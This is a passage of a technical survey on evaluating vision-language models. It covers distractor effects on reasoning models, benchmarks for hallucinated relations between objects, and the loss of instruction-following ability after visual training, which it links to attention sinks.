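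Five reasoning models in the study share Qwen2.5-VL-7B's architecture, and all five kept a smaller share of their accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. Among the five, MMR1 kept the largest share and OpenVLThinker the smallest. In the Qwen3-VL pair, the reasoning model also kept a smaller share than its counterpart. Five of these six comparisons use the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B result, so a lucky score for that model would have affected all five. In the sixth, the difference between the two models' losses was about 14 questions out of 506.

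The reasoning models did not show the same disadvantage when Sun and colleagues damaged the images with blur, noise and similar effects. On the same 506 questions, they kept on average 1.3 points more of their accuracy than the ordinary models with damaged images, but 5.0 points less with distractors. Damage still lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by similar amounts. Across six general benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 73.0% to 60.7%, and Vision-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture, fell from 73.7% to 60.8%.

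One explanation is that blur removes detail before the model starts to reason, and reasoning cannot restore it. A distractor leaves the detail in place but adds facts, such as an extra length beside a triangle, from which a model can build a plausible argument. The more steps a model writes, the more chances it has to include one of those facts, and each later step can build on it. Idis supports part of this explanation, since blocking the answer's access to distractor features in the reasoning improved the answers.

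The responses on Distract-Bench support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its correct ones. However, its error rate was already 18.4% without distractors and rose only to 21.9% with them, so most of its wrong answers would probably have been wrong anyway. A model stuck on a hard question may mention everything in the picture, including a distractor that didn't cause its difficulty.

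The kind of training, rather than the length of the reasoning, could also be responsible. R1-OneVision scored 71.9% on the original images, eight points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so its training seems to have reduced its general ability. It was also more vulnerable to false text in Cai and colleagues' test. On Caltech-101, another set of object photographs, the most harmful kind of added text lowered its accuracy from 96.5% to 84.7%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 99.1% to 97.2%. A tester could separate the two explanations by varying how long one model reasons without changing its weights. Bae and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Flash on Idis and found it less accurate at its high reasoning setting than at its low one.

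## Testing for hallucinated relations between objects

A model can describe a photograph wrongly in three ways. It can invent an object, such as a man beside the van in the street photograph. It can give a real object the wrong attribute, such as calling the red bicycle blue. It can also get the relation between real objects wrong, such as saying the woman is riding the bicycle when she isn't, which is called a relation hallucination. Researchers first counted invented objects, and the later tests for relations inherited some of the weaknesses of that work.

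### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced a measure called CHAIR in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). A program picks out the object words in a caption and compares them with a list of objects that people have marked in the picture:

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{objects mentioned that are not in the picture}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

The caption "A woman rides a bicycle past a dog and a fountain" mentions four objects, and only the fountain is missing from the street photograph, so the score is 25%. The caption is also wrong that the woman is riding the bicycle, but this doesn't affect the score because it counts only objects.

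POPE (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) replaced captions with questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The correct answer to half of the questions is "yes", and the other half ask about absent objects. These are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. Yes/no answers are easy to score, but the scores depend on accurate labels. When Neuhaus and Hein relabelled POPE's images in *RePOPE* (2025), they found errors spread unevenly across the questions, and the corrected labels changed the ranking of models.

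### Yes/no questions about relations

*Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) extended this method to relations. Its test, R-Bench, has 11,651 questions of two types. An image-level question is about the whole picture, such as "Is there a woman riding a bicycle in the image?" An instance-level question is about two particular objects, which the researchers mark with a red and a green box or with coloured masks.

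The difference matters when a picture contains several objects of the same kind. Suppose a second woman is cycling in the background. A model that misidentifies the nearer woman as riding would still answer the image-level question correctly, but an instance-level question about the nearer woman would reveal the mistake.

The researchers scored four models on selections of questions with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. For comparison, they asked POPE-style questions about objects in the same collection of photographs.

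| Model | Objects | Relations, image-level | Relations, instance-level (boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.3% | 71.2% | 53.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 78.8% | 69.3% | 52.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.1% | 73.7% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-VL | 86.6% | 79.2% | 58.8% |

The instance-level scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models recognize the marked objects but can't tell how they relate. The evidence that they recognize the objects is mixed. The models correctly named the object in a box 71% to 76% of the time, so if errors on the two boxes were independent, they would identify both objects only 50% to 58% of the time. Their true ability is somewhat higher, because the scoring counted "bike" as wrong where the label was "bicycle". Still, some of the failures may come from trouble identifying the boxed objects rather than the relation between them.

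False statements also have to be plausible, or a model can reject them without using the image. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *MMRel* that older tests used random replacements such as "man riding shirt". Their test covers positions, actions and comparisons of attributes such as size. They made false statements about positions and comparisons by swapping the two objects. For actions, they had GPT-3.5 suggest plausible ones, such as "man bakes cake" for a picture of a man eating cake, and people checked the results.

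On photographs, GPT-4o correctly judged 94.8% of MMRel's statements comparing objects but only 59.1% of its statements about their positions. It accepted 98% of the true statements about position and about 80% of the false ones. The false statements are reversals of true ones, so GPT-4o must often have accepted both versions, agreeing, for example, that a dog was to the left of a cat and that the cat was to the left of the dog.

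A third test, Reefknot (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has 21,880 yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It separates "perceptive" relations, which are mostly positions such as "behind", from "cognitive" ones, which are mostly actions such as "eating". In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) later ran GPT-5.1 on 4,107 of the yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

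| Reefknot questions | GPT-4o (2024, all questions) | GPT-5.1 (2026, a selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Position, yes/no | 67.4% | 72.0% |
| Position, multiple choice | 59.1% | 74.1% |
| Action, yes/no | 73.7% | 80.6% |
| Action, multiple choice | 88.5% | 95.4% |

The newer model does better on all four, though the different selections of questions make the size of the improvement uncertain. Position is still harder than action. In the 2024 results from Zheng and colleagues, six of the twelve models, including GPT-4o, made more errors about actions than positions when the questions were open, although the researchers write that position was harder for every model and setting. The large difference in multiple choice may come partly from the wrong options, which they picked at random. If a picture shows a boy with a plate of food, a random verb is usually easy to rule out, but a random preposition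 may well describe the picture.

### The score of a constant answer

A yes/no test needs a baseline, which is the score of a model that gives the same answer to everything. If a share s of the correct answers are "yes", a model that accepts a share r of the true statements and rejects a share t of the false ones has an accuracy of

$$A = s\,r + (1-s)\,t$$

A model that always answers "yes" has r = 1 and t = 0, so its accuracy is s. One that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 1 − s.

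Shin and colleagues tested five open models on 3,466 questions from R-Bench, first with upright images and then with the images turned 90 degrees in either direction.

| Model | Score, upright | Points lost, turned clockwise | Points lost, turned anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 81.16% | 3.87 | 3.72 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 80.29% | 1.44 | 1.73 |
| InternVL2-8B | 79.80% | 4.44 | 4.18 |
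| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78.02% | 5.95 | 5.37 |
| DeepSeek-Janus-7B | 64.66% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Four of the models lost between 1 and 6 points. Janus scored 64.66% all three times, and by far the most likely explanation is that it ignored the picture and always answered "yes". Of R-Bench's 7,883 image-level questions, 5,134 have the answer "yes", so a constant "yes" would score 65.1% on the full set. A random selection of 3,466 questions could easily contain 64.66% "yes" answers, but Shin and colleagues do not give the split for their selection, so the match isn't proven.

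The other scores are also less impressive against this baseline. Llama-3.2's 81% is 31 points better than a coin toss but only about 16 points better than always giving the same answer.

A larger share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" can make old models appear to improve. *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026) lists image-level R-Bench scores of 78.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77.6% for InstructBLIP-7B, seven and eight points above the 2024 results for models of the same names. On the balanced questions used in 2024, LLaVA-1.5 accepted 96.9% of true statements and rejected 45.6% of false ones. On the unbalanced set, where 65.1% of the correct answers are "yes", those same rates would give an accuracy of 79.0%, and InstructBLIP's rates would give 77.5%. Both figures are close to the 2026 scores, so those scores probably come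 from the unbalanced set.

On some yes/no tests, the best constant answer is "no". The What's Up test pairs each photograph with four statements, only one of which is true, so rejecting every statement scores 75%. *RECAP* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect false answers about spatial relations, put these statements to models as yes/no questions. InternVL3.5-8B got 42.8% right, even with the least confident fifth of its answers excluded, and Qwen3-VL-8B got 82.7% right under the same conditions. Across What's Up and a second test, InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted 67% to 86% of false statements, and Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 22% to 27%.

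Averaging r and t removes the effect of the mix of true and false relations, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Reporting the two rates separately is also useful, because r measures how often the model recognizes true relations and t measures how often it rejects false ones.

### Turned and damaged images

The commercial models in the rotation study also did worse on turned images, some of them drastically.

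| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot yes/no, upright | 76.6% | 75.4% | 72.3% |
| Reefknot yes/no, turned | 73.0% | 71.7% | 65.2% |
| Reefknot multiple choice, upright | 88.5% | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Reefknot multiple choice, turned | 82.6% | 80.9% | 73.3% |
| R-Bench, upright | 80.2% | 76.0% | 79.7% |
| R-Bench, turned | 78.5% | 48.9% | 72.7% |
| MMRel, upright | 89.8% | 90.9% | 64.0% |
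| MMRel, turned | 58.8% | 53.3% | 30.5% |

Some of these losses may not be errors. If a picture shows a dog to the left of a cat, rotating it a quarter turn clockwise puts the dog above the cat. Shin and colleagues keep "left" as the correct answer because people mentally turn a picture upright. But the models received no instruction to do that, and one that describes the picture as displayed would reject both "the dog is left of the cat" and its reverse, scoring 50% on such pairs. This could account for much of the fall on MMRel, where about half of the yes/no questions concern position. Robustness tests should use relations that do not change with rotation, such as "eating", or tell the model which way is up.

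Some of the low scores need another explanation. If the MMRel selection is balanced like the full test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 30.5% is far below what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Perhaps the scoring could not find a "yes" or "no" in many of its replies. Gemini's 48.9% on R-Bench is easier to explain, because "yes" is more often the correct answer there and a model that starts answering "no" more often loses points quickly.

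Blur and noise have a smaller effect. On Reefknot, GPT-5.1 lost 9 to 12 points on multiple-choice questions about position when the researchers blurred the images, added noise, made them blocky or altered the colour saturation. It lost 2 to 6 points on the other types of question.

Shin and colleagues also report losses of 9 to 12 points on R-Bench, but they appear to have calculated these from GPT-5.1's MMRel score of 89.83% instead of its R-Bench score of 80.15%. Relative to the R-Bench score, the saturation change lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and the other three kinds of damage made no difference or raised it by a fraction of a point.

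R-Bench may have little room left to distinguish between models. GPT-5.1 scores no higher on it than Llama-3.2-11B, a much weaker model on most tasks. This may be because some questions are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Wu and colleagues warn that their manual filtering may have missed some of these.

### Checking relations in free text

A model that correctly answers yes/no questions about relations may still state a false relation when asked to describe a picture. *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) introduces Tri-HE, a test that works on ordinary answers. GPT-4 splits each answer into triplets of the form (object, relation, object). It then checks whether each triplet appears in or follows from a scene graph, which is a list of the objects and relations in the picture, drawn up largely by people.

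The definitions distinguish three kinds of mistake. An object hallucination is a triplet with an object that is not in the picture. A relation hallucination is a triplet whose objects are both in the picture but whose relation occurs nowhere in it. If the objects and the relation all occur in the picture but the triplet combines them wrongly, the mistake is a "prediction error", which is not a hallucination under these definitions.

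Suppose a model describes the street photograph like this: "A woman is riding a bicycle, and a dog sits near her. A van is parked at the kerb with a man standing by it. Another bicycle is on display in the shop window." For simplicity, we treat both mentions of a bicycle as the same object.

| Triplet | In the scene? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (woman, riding, bicycle) | Both objects, but no riding | Relation hallucination |
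| (dog, near, woman) | Yes | Correct |
| (van, parked at, kerb) | Yes | Correct |
| (man, standing by, van) | No man | Object hallucination |
| (bicycle, in, shop window) | The poster is in the window, not the bicycle | Prediction error |

The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated triplets divided by the number of all triplets, here 2/5, or 40%. For a set of questions, Tri-HE takes the average of the rates for the individual answers:

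$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\text{hallucinated triplets in answer } q}{\text{all triplets in answer } q}$$

The fifth triplet is awkward to classify because it attaches a real relation to the wrong object. Most people would call that a relation hallucination, since it is a false statement about how objects relate. The judging procedure probably counts it as one too, because GPT-4 only has to decide whether the triplet follows from the scene graph. Counting it would raise the rate to 60%.

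The test has 1,226 questions about 300 photographs. In the main comparison of seven open models, the hallucination rate ranged from 37.5% for InternLM-XComposer2 to 51.8% for MiniGPT-4. Relation hallucinations made up 18% to 25% of triplets, and object hallucinations made up 17% to 27%. Five of the seven models made more errors about relations than about objects, though the difference was often only a few percentage points.

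These rates probably overstate how often the models were wrong. A photograph contains far more relations than anyone writes down. The judge is given only the scene graph, which has 19 triplets on average, so it may count a true but unrecorded relation as invented. The questions also require common-sense inferences, such as whether a station is busy, which go beyond what the picture strictly shows.

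To check GPT-4's judgments, Wu and colleagues asked people to rate answers about 20 of the photographs. The correlation between GPT-4's triplet rates and the human ratings ranged from 0.43 for MiniGPT-4's answers to 0.81 for LLaVA's. For every model, it was higher than when GPT-4 judged whole sentences. This agreement is good enough to compare models whose rates are far apart, but not to rank two that differ by a couple of points.

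### Habits learned from captions

One likely cause of false relations is that some things usually appear together in training data. Wu and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 a picture of a person holding a hair dryer without using it, and the model said she was drying her hair. Another picture showed a cat in a football kit sitting with a ball. The model wrongly said yes when asked whether a "soccer player" was kicking the ball, but answered correctly when asked whether a "cat" was. Since the picture was the same both times, the error depended on the word in the question and the actions that usually go with it.

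The researchers also found that LLaVA-1.5 was more likely to report a false relation if that relation often occurred with something in the picture. For instance, the more often a relation appeared with "man swings bat" in training captions, the more likely the model was to falsely report it in a picture of a man swinging a bat.

Captions give models little practice with relations. The 591,753 captions of COCO, a photograph collection that many developers use for training, contain 2.13 million object words but only 765,000 relation words, about a fifth of which are spatial. About 97,500 captions contain no relation word, while only 419 contain no object word. *Stitch and Tell* (2025) examined several other collections and also found explicit positions in only a small fraction of samples. This fits the finding that position is harder for models than action, because a caption writer has reason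 to mention that a man is eating but seldom that he sits to the left of a lamp.

Tri-HE gives weaker support for this explanation. Relation hallucinations were only about 2 to 5 points less common, averaged over questions, for the fifth of object pairs that each model mentioned most. Wu and colleagues also counted pairs in the models' own answers rather than in the training data, so a frequent pair could just be easy to describe.

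### Where the objects are and which one the question is about

Learned expectations about how objects are usually arranged can't explain every error, since there is no reason to expect a red circle on one side of a blue square rather than the other. To answer "Is the square to the left or right of the circle?", a model must locate both objects and distinguish the target (the square), whose position is in question, from the reference (the circle).

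Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested both requirements in ten open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They swapped either the two objects in the picture or their names in the question. Each swap reverses the correct answer, and a model gets credit only if it is right both before and after. The table shows results for five of the models on photographs from What's Up. The last column is the square of the accuracy, the expected score if errors before and after the swap were unrelated.

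| Model | Accuracy | Both right, names exchanged | Both right, objects exchanged | Accuracy squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 84.5% | 72.9% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.4% | 75.2% | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 88.9% | 81.0% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.3% | 89.2% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 96.3% | 94.3% | 92.2% | 92.8% |

These models' paired scores are about what their accuracy alone would predict, so the pairs reveal little extra inconsistency, though Song and colleagues are right to stress that high accuracy can hide it. Paired scores are more informative for a model that relies on a fixed answer. Given written descriptions of drawings of coloured shapes, the Vicuna backbones of some LLaVA models answered "left" or "above" nearly every time, which gave them 50% accuracy but paired scores of 0%.

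The researchers used activation patching to find out how LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B identify a relation between objects. They ran each model on two scenes with opposite answers, copied the activations of certain tokens at one layer from the first run into the second, and checked whether the second run's answer changed to match the first run's. If it did, those activations carried information that determines the answer.

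When the two scenes differed in the positions of the objects, copying worked at the visual tokens in the early and middle layers, at the names of the two objects in the question in the middle layers, and at the last token before the answer in the late layers. The model seems to attach each object's location to its name in the question and then compare the two locations. Huynh and colleagues found that the content of distractors also reached the answer through the question's tokens.

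Another experiment tested whether the location attached to a name affects the answer. The researchers separately averaged the activations for objects on the left and on the right, after removing what depended on colour and shape. They used the difference between the two averages to swap the locations attached to the names in the question, without changing the picture. At the most effective layer, this reversed the answer in 75% of cases for LLaVA, 94% for InternVL and 88% for Pixtral. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

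The models represent an object's role in the question separately from its location. The activations for "blue square" differ in a consistent direction depending on whether the square is the target or the reference, and shifting them toward the wrong role made the models less likely to answer correctly. A model could therefore have both locations right and still give the reverse answer because it has confused which object the question is about. Strengthening the role signal made answers more consistent, so doing this is a possible remedy.

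The patching experiments used only pairs of scenes that the model judged correctly, so they show how the model reaches a correct answer but not which step fails when its answer is wrong.

Separate evidence suggests that location is sometimes the problem. In *Geo3R*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 about three-dimensional relations, such as which of two objects is higher or closer and whether they face each other. The model averaged 44.5%, slightly below the 45.8% expected from guessing. The researchers argue that models rely on where objects appear in the flat image, which can be misleading. For example, a distant lamp may hang higher than a nearby one yet appear lower in the photograph. This explanation is plausible for height and distance, but LLaVA-1.5 is an old model that may also have misunderstood the questions.

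*Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models recognize a full caption with how well they recognize each of its parts separately. Failure to combine the parts accounted for only some of the errors. Recognition of relations worsened mainly when captions contained more relations, while extra objects or attributes often helped. The paper tested models that match images with captions, so its results may not fully apply to models that write answers.

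### The same scene in words

If a model also fails when it reads a description of the scene, the picture can't be the only problem. Experiments that compare pictures with written descriptions give opposite results, depending on the scene.

Models did better on several tests of spatial puzzles when they received text without an image. On SpatialEval, a 2024 test with mazes, maps and similar tasks, text-only models outperformed vision-language models that received the same information as an image, according to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026). *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) cites a result for SPaRC, a set of puzzles about drawing a path through a grid, on which o4-mini solved 15.8% from text and 5.6% from images. On related puzzles in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved only 2.8% when it received the image along with the text, far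 fewer than with the text alone. Since the model still had the text, the image must have interfered.

Vision-language models do better with pictures than with written descriptions when a scene has only two or three objects. Song and colleagues gave their models What's Up scenes in both forms, and also gave the descriptions to the text-only language models they were built on.

| Model | Photograph | Description | Backbone, description |
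|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.4% | 62.5% | 52.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 84.5% | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.3% | 80.5% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 96.3% | 88.3% | 90.5% |

All ten models did better with the pictures than with the descriptions, here and on drawings of coloured shapes. The modality gap for Qwen3-VL-8B on What's Up is therefore about −14 points. Most of the vision-language models also beat their backbones on the descriptions, so visual training seems to have improved their grasp of spatial language. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) found the same on a different set of written scenes, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% and its backbone 37.9%.

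The tasks behind the two groups of results differ in how many positions a model needs and how precise they must be. Judging whether a mug is left of a plate requires only a rough location for each. A path puzzle requires the exact row and column of every mark, which a text version supplies directly. The descriptions of the coloured shapes are less direct. For example, they list the objects "from left to right", so the model has to infer the relation between two objects from their order in the list.

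Newer models still have trouble with exact positions. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking could report which cells of a 15 by 15 grid were occupied. All the grids were images, but some marked the occupied cells with text symbols and others with filled squares. Scores, which combined how many occupied cells the model found with how many of its reported cells were right, were 34 to 54 points lower with the squares. The study used only fifteen grids, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The models could read exact positions from an image when the marks were text, so images do carry layout information that they can use.

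For a single photograph, a tester can narrow down the source of an error by splitting the task into two steps. *Seeing Isn't Enough* did this for printed problems by having the models extract the text from the image and then solve the problem from their own extraction. With the street photograph, the model would first write down where the woman and the bicycle are and what she is doing, then answer from those notes without the image. If the notes wrongly describe her as riding, the model made the error while reading the picture or putting it into words. If the notes are right and only the answer given directly from the image is wrong, the model had access to the relation but did not use it.

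## Testing whether visual training weakened instruction following

A vision-language model can interpret a photograph correctly and still fail to follow an instruction about how to answer. For example, a user might ask for a description of the street in three sentences without commas and get five sentences with commas. The photograph may have interfered, or visual training may have weakened the model's ability to follow any instruction. Comparing the model before and after visual training can check for the second cause.

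Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) ran this comparison on released open models in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*. They copied the language part out of each vision-language model, keeping its weights from after visual training, and ran it as a text-only model. They gave the same text prompts to a text-only reference model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the reference was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model from the same developer that can already follow instructions.

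The text-only reference model is not always the exact model that the developer started from. The developer may have trained an earlier version on images and taught it to follow instructions afterwards. Part of the difference then comes from the later instruction training rather than from the images.

### Rules that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test built from 25 kinds of rule that a simple program can check, which avoids matters of opinion such as whether a reply is "funny" or "not too long". A rule may ban commas, require 450 to 500 words, demand an exact closing phrase or ask for the whole answer in capital letters. The test has 541 prompts, each with one or more rules. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires the name, place and year in fewer than 487 words.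 The program checks only the length, so an answer with the wrong name would pass.

The prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which the model obeys every rule, and the instruction-level score is the share of individual rules it obeys. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level. Both scores come in a strict and a loose version. Under strict scoring, a reply that ends with the required phrase in bold fails because the asterisks that mark the bold text prevent a match. Loose scoring also checks versions of the reply with such marks, the first line or the last line removed, so a reply that is too long can pass if dropping a line brings it under the limit.

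A published IFEval score may be any of these four numbers or their average. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the average. Choi and colleagues use the strict prompt-level score, which is the most demanding of the four.

IFEval covers only part of what users ask for. It leaves out instructions that no simple program can check, such as "describe only the objects, not the background". Separate tests, such as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), are also needed to measure how well models follow instructions when an image is present.

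### Lost and gained prompts

Choi and colleagues counted the prompts that the reference passed and the vision-language model failed ("lost"), and those with the opposite result ("gained"). The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Vision-language model | Text-only reference | Lost | Gained | Net loss, points | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | 43 | 33 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
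| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56 | 27 | 5.4 | 10.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83 | 40 | 7.9 | 15.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96 | 48 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91 | 39 | 9.6 | 20.8 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 126 | 25 | 18.7 | 67.6 |

The researchers keep Molmo2-O separate from the other five as a control, because its backbone differs in a way that matters for their explanation.

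Some of these differences could be luck, and McNemar's test estimates how likely that is. It ignores the prompts that both models passed or both failed, since those don't favour either model. If the two models were equally good, each remaining prompt would be as likely to count as lost as gained, like the toss of a coin. With b lost and c gained prompts, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

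The statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it is (91 − 39)²/130 = 20.8, which would occur by chance about once in 200,000 tries, so the loss is clear. For InternVL3.5-8B, it is (43 − 33)²/76 = 1.3, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

InternVL3.5-8B may still have become worse at following instructions, since its counts are compatible with anything from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 5. Although the score hardly moved, 76 of the 541 prompts changed from pass to fail or back. Someone who replaced Qwen3-8B with InternVL3.5-8B would find that 43 prompts that used to work no longer did, a loss of predictability that isn't visible in the average score.

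The broken rules differ between models. Among Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 91 lost prompts, 28 broke a rule about punctuation, nearly always the ban on commas, and 17 broke a rule about length. Qwen3-VL-8B lost only three prompts over punctuation. One lost prompt required a 1,200-word essay, and the model wrote a shorter one. Another required the phrase "My answer is maybe", but the model wrote "My answer".

### Which abilities suffer

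Scores on tests of knowledge and reading held up much better. None of the six models fell by more than 2.3 points on MMLU or on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and the averages rose slightly. Scores on three other tests fell along with those on IFEval: GSM8K (school arithmetic), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding in which the model returns a block of scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 14.3, 9.8 and 11.2 points on them, respectively.

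Choi and colleagues call IFEval and these three tests "format-sensitive" because a program extracts the answer from the model's reply, and a small formatting error can make a good answer count as wrong. The label is doubtful for arithmetic, since the GSM8K scores come from a flexible rule for finding the answer, and some of that loss may be weaker reasoning. Coding also fits the label poorly. Scores on a coding test rose by 7.3 points on average over the five main models, and by 21.4 for InternVL3-8B, even though one misplaced symbol can stop a program from running.

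### Separating images from further training

Any further training can make a model forget things, so a lower score after visual training doesn't show that the images caused the drop. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for a model with further training on text alone, and found Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which the developer adapted to handle very long texts. It has the same reference as Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

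| Test | Change after further text training | Change after visual training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| GSM8K | +5.5 | −14.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −4.0 | −9.8 |
| EQ-Bench | −2.2 | −11.2 |

The developer may have trained the two models for different lengths of time and with different methods, so the researchers also ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 10,000 steps with the same batch size and learning rate, one on questions and answers about images and the other on Tülu, a collection of general text instructions. The starting model scored 59.9% on IFEval. The image-trained copy dropped to 34.2% after 3,000 steps and ended at 43.6%, while the text-trained copy ended at 55.8%.

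Visual training as developers usually do it therefore weakens instruction following more than text training of the same length. But the two collections differ in content as well as in whether they include images. Tülu trains a model to carry out varied written instructions, which is close to what IFEval measures. To isolate the effect of the images, both runs would need to use the same questions and answers.

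### A proposed mechanism: attention sinks

Attention weights have to add up to one, even when none of the earlier tokens are relevant to the current one. Language models handle this by putting much of the weight on an early position, often the first token, regardless of its meaning. This position, which researchers call an attention sink, absorbs weight that would otherwise spread over irrelevant words.

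Choi and colleagues propose that visual training damages the sink because the vector at the sink position contains a few extremely large numbers. A model computes a token's key by multiplying the token's vector ξ by a matrix W of learned weights, and it computes queries similarly. If fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the key changes by ΔW·ξ, which grows with the size of ξ. A small change in the weights can therefore shift the sink's match score much more than the scores of ordinary tokens. If the sink no longer has the highest score, softmax moves attention weight to other tokens that are no more useful.

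The effect on a single attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer) depends on two quantities. Let a be the share of attention on the sink before training, and

$$G = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

the sink's lead. Let B be the largest change that training makes to the difference between the sink's match score and any other token's. After training, the sink keeps a share a′ of at least

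$$a' \ge \frac{1}{1+e^{\,B-G}}$$

For a head with 90% of its attention on the sink, G is 2.2. The sink keeps at least 77% of the attention if B is 1, but this guaranteed minimum falls to 14% if B is 4.

As the last step in their explanation, Choi and colleagues hypothesize that scattered attention makes a model track exact words and symbols less reliably, and the resulting errors immediately fail a strict check. A fact such as the capital of France is stored mainly in other parts of the network, so scores on knowledge tests would fall less.

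The design of the backbone can limit the damage. Qwen3 divides each head's queries and keys by their own size before comparing them. Doubling ξ then doubles both the key and its divisor, so the large values at the sink no longer magnify the change. Qwen2.5 has no such step. Olmo 3, the backbone of Molmo2-O, divides by the combined size of all the heads in a layer, so the weaker heads stay weak. The order of the losses in the table of lost and gained prompts matches these differences in design.

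### Predicting the loss before training

If the mechanism is right, a backbone with a weak sink is a risky choice, and a developer could identify one before any visual training. Sink Strength is the median of G over all heads and token positions in roughly the last ten layers of the text-only model. Measuring it takes 15 short prompts and about eight seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters.

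Qwen3-8B has a Sink Strength of 2.36, which corresponds to 91% of attention on the sink. The figures are 1.44 (81%) for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, 1.18 (76%) for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.24 (56%) for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Ranking the six vision-language models by Sink Strength gives almost the same order as ranking them by IFEval loss, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

Six models is a small sample, and they supply only four different values of Sink Strength because some share a reference. The correlation was 0.88 in a larger set of 17 models, but 13 have backbones from the Qwen family. The prediction can be far off outside that family. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B lost 10.9 points and Idefics3-8B lost 22.7, although their Mistral and Llama backbones both have a Sink Strength of about −0.2. Qwen3 also differs from Qwen2.5 in its training data and its later training, and either difference could explain why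 models built on Qwen3 lose less.

Other measurements fit the mechanism poorly. In the late layers, the first token receives almost no attention in InternVL3-8B (0.005%) but still receives 50% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. If the loss came from the collapse of the attention sink, InternVL3-8B should have lost far more, but it lost 8.9 points and LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 7.9. Choi and colleagues argue that the strength of individual heads matters more than this average.

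The order of events in the 3-billion-parameter experiment is harder to explain. In the first 1,000 steps of visual training, the IFEval score dropped from 59.9% to 36.8%, but Sink Strength rose from 0.41 to 0.54. Over the remaining steps, Sink Strength fell to 0.20 while the IFEval score partly recovered. The researchers reply that Sink Strength indicates the state in which a model ends up, not the moment of the loss. Sink Strength could therefore still be a useful warning sign, but it fell only after the IFEval score had dropped, so its fall is unlikely to have caused that drop.

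Adding Qwen3's normalizing step to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before training it on images also failed to protect instruction following. The modified model scored only 11% on IFEval at the first check and stayed below the unmodified version throughout. A backbone may need to be trained with this step from the beginning. Until someone trains two otherwise identical backbones, one with the step and one without, Sink Strength is best used as a quick screen for risky backbones, followed by an IFEval run.

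### Training with and without format instructions

A simpler explanation is the content of the training examples. If the questions about images never say how to answer, the model isn't trained to follow such instructions and may come to reply in one style by default.

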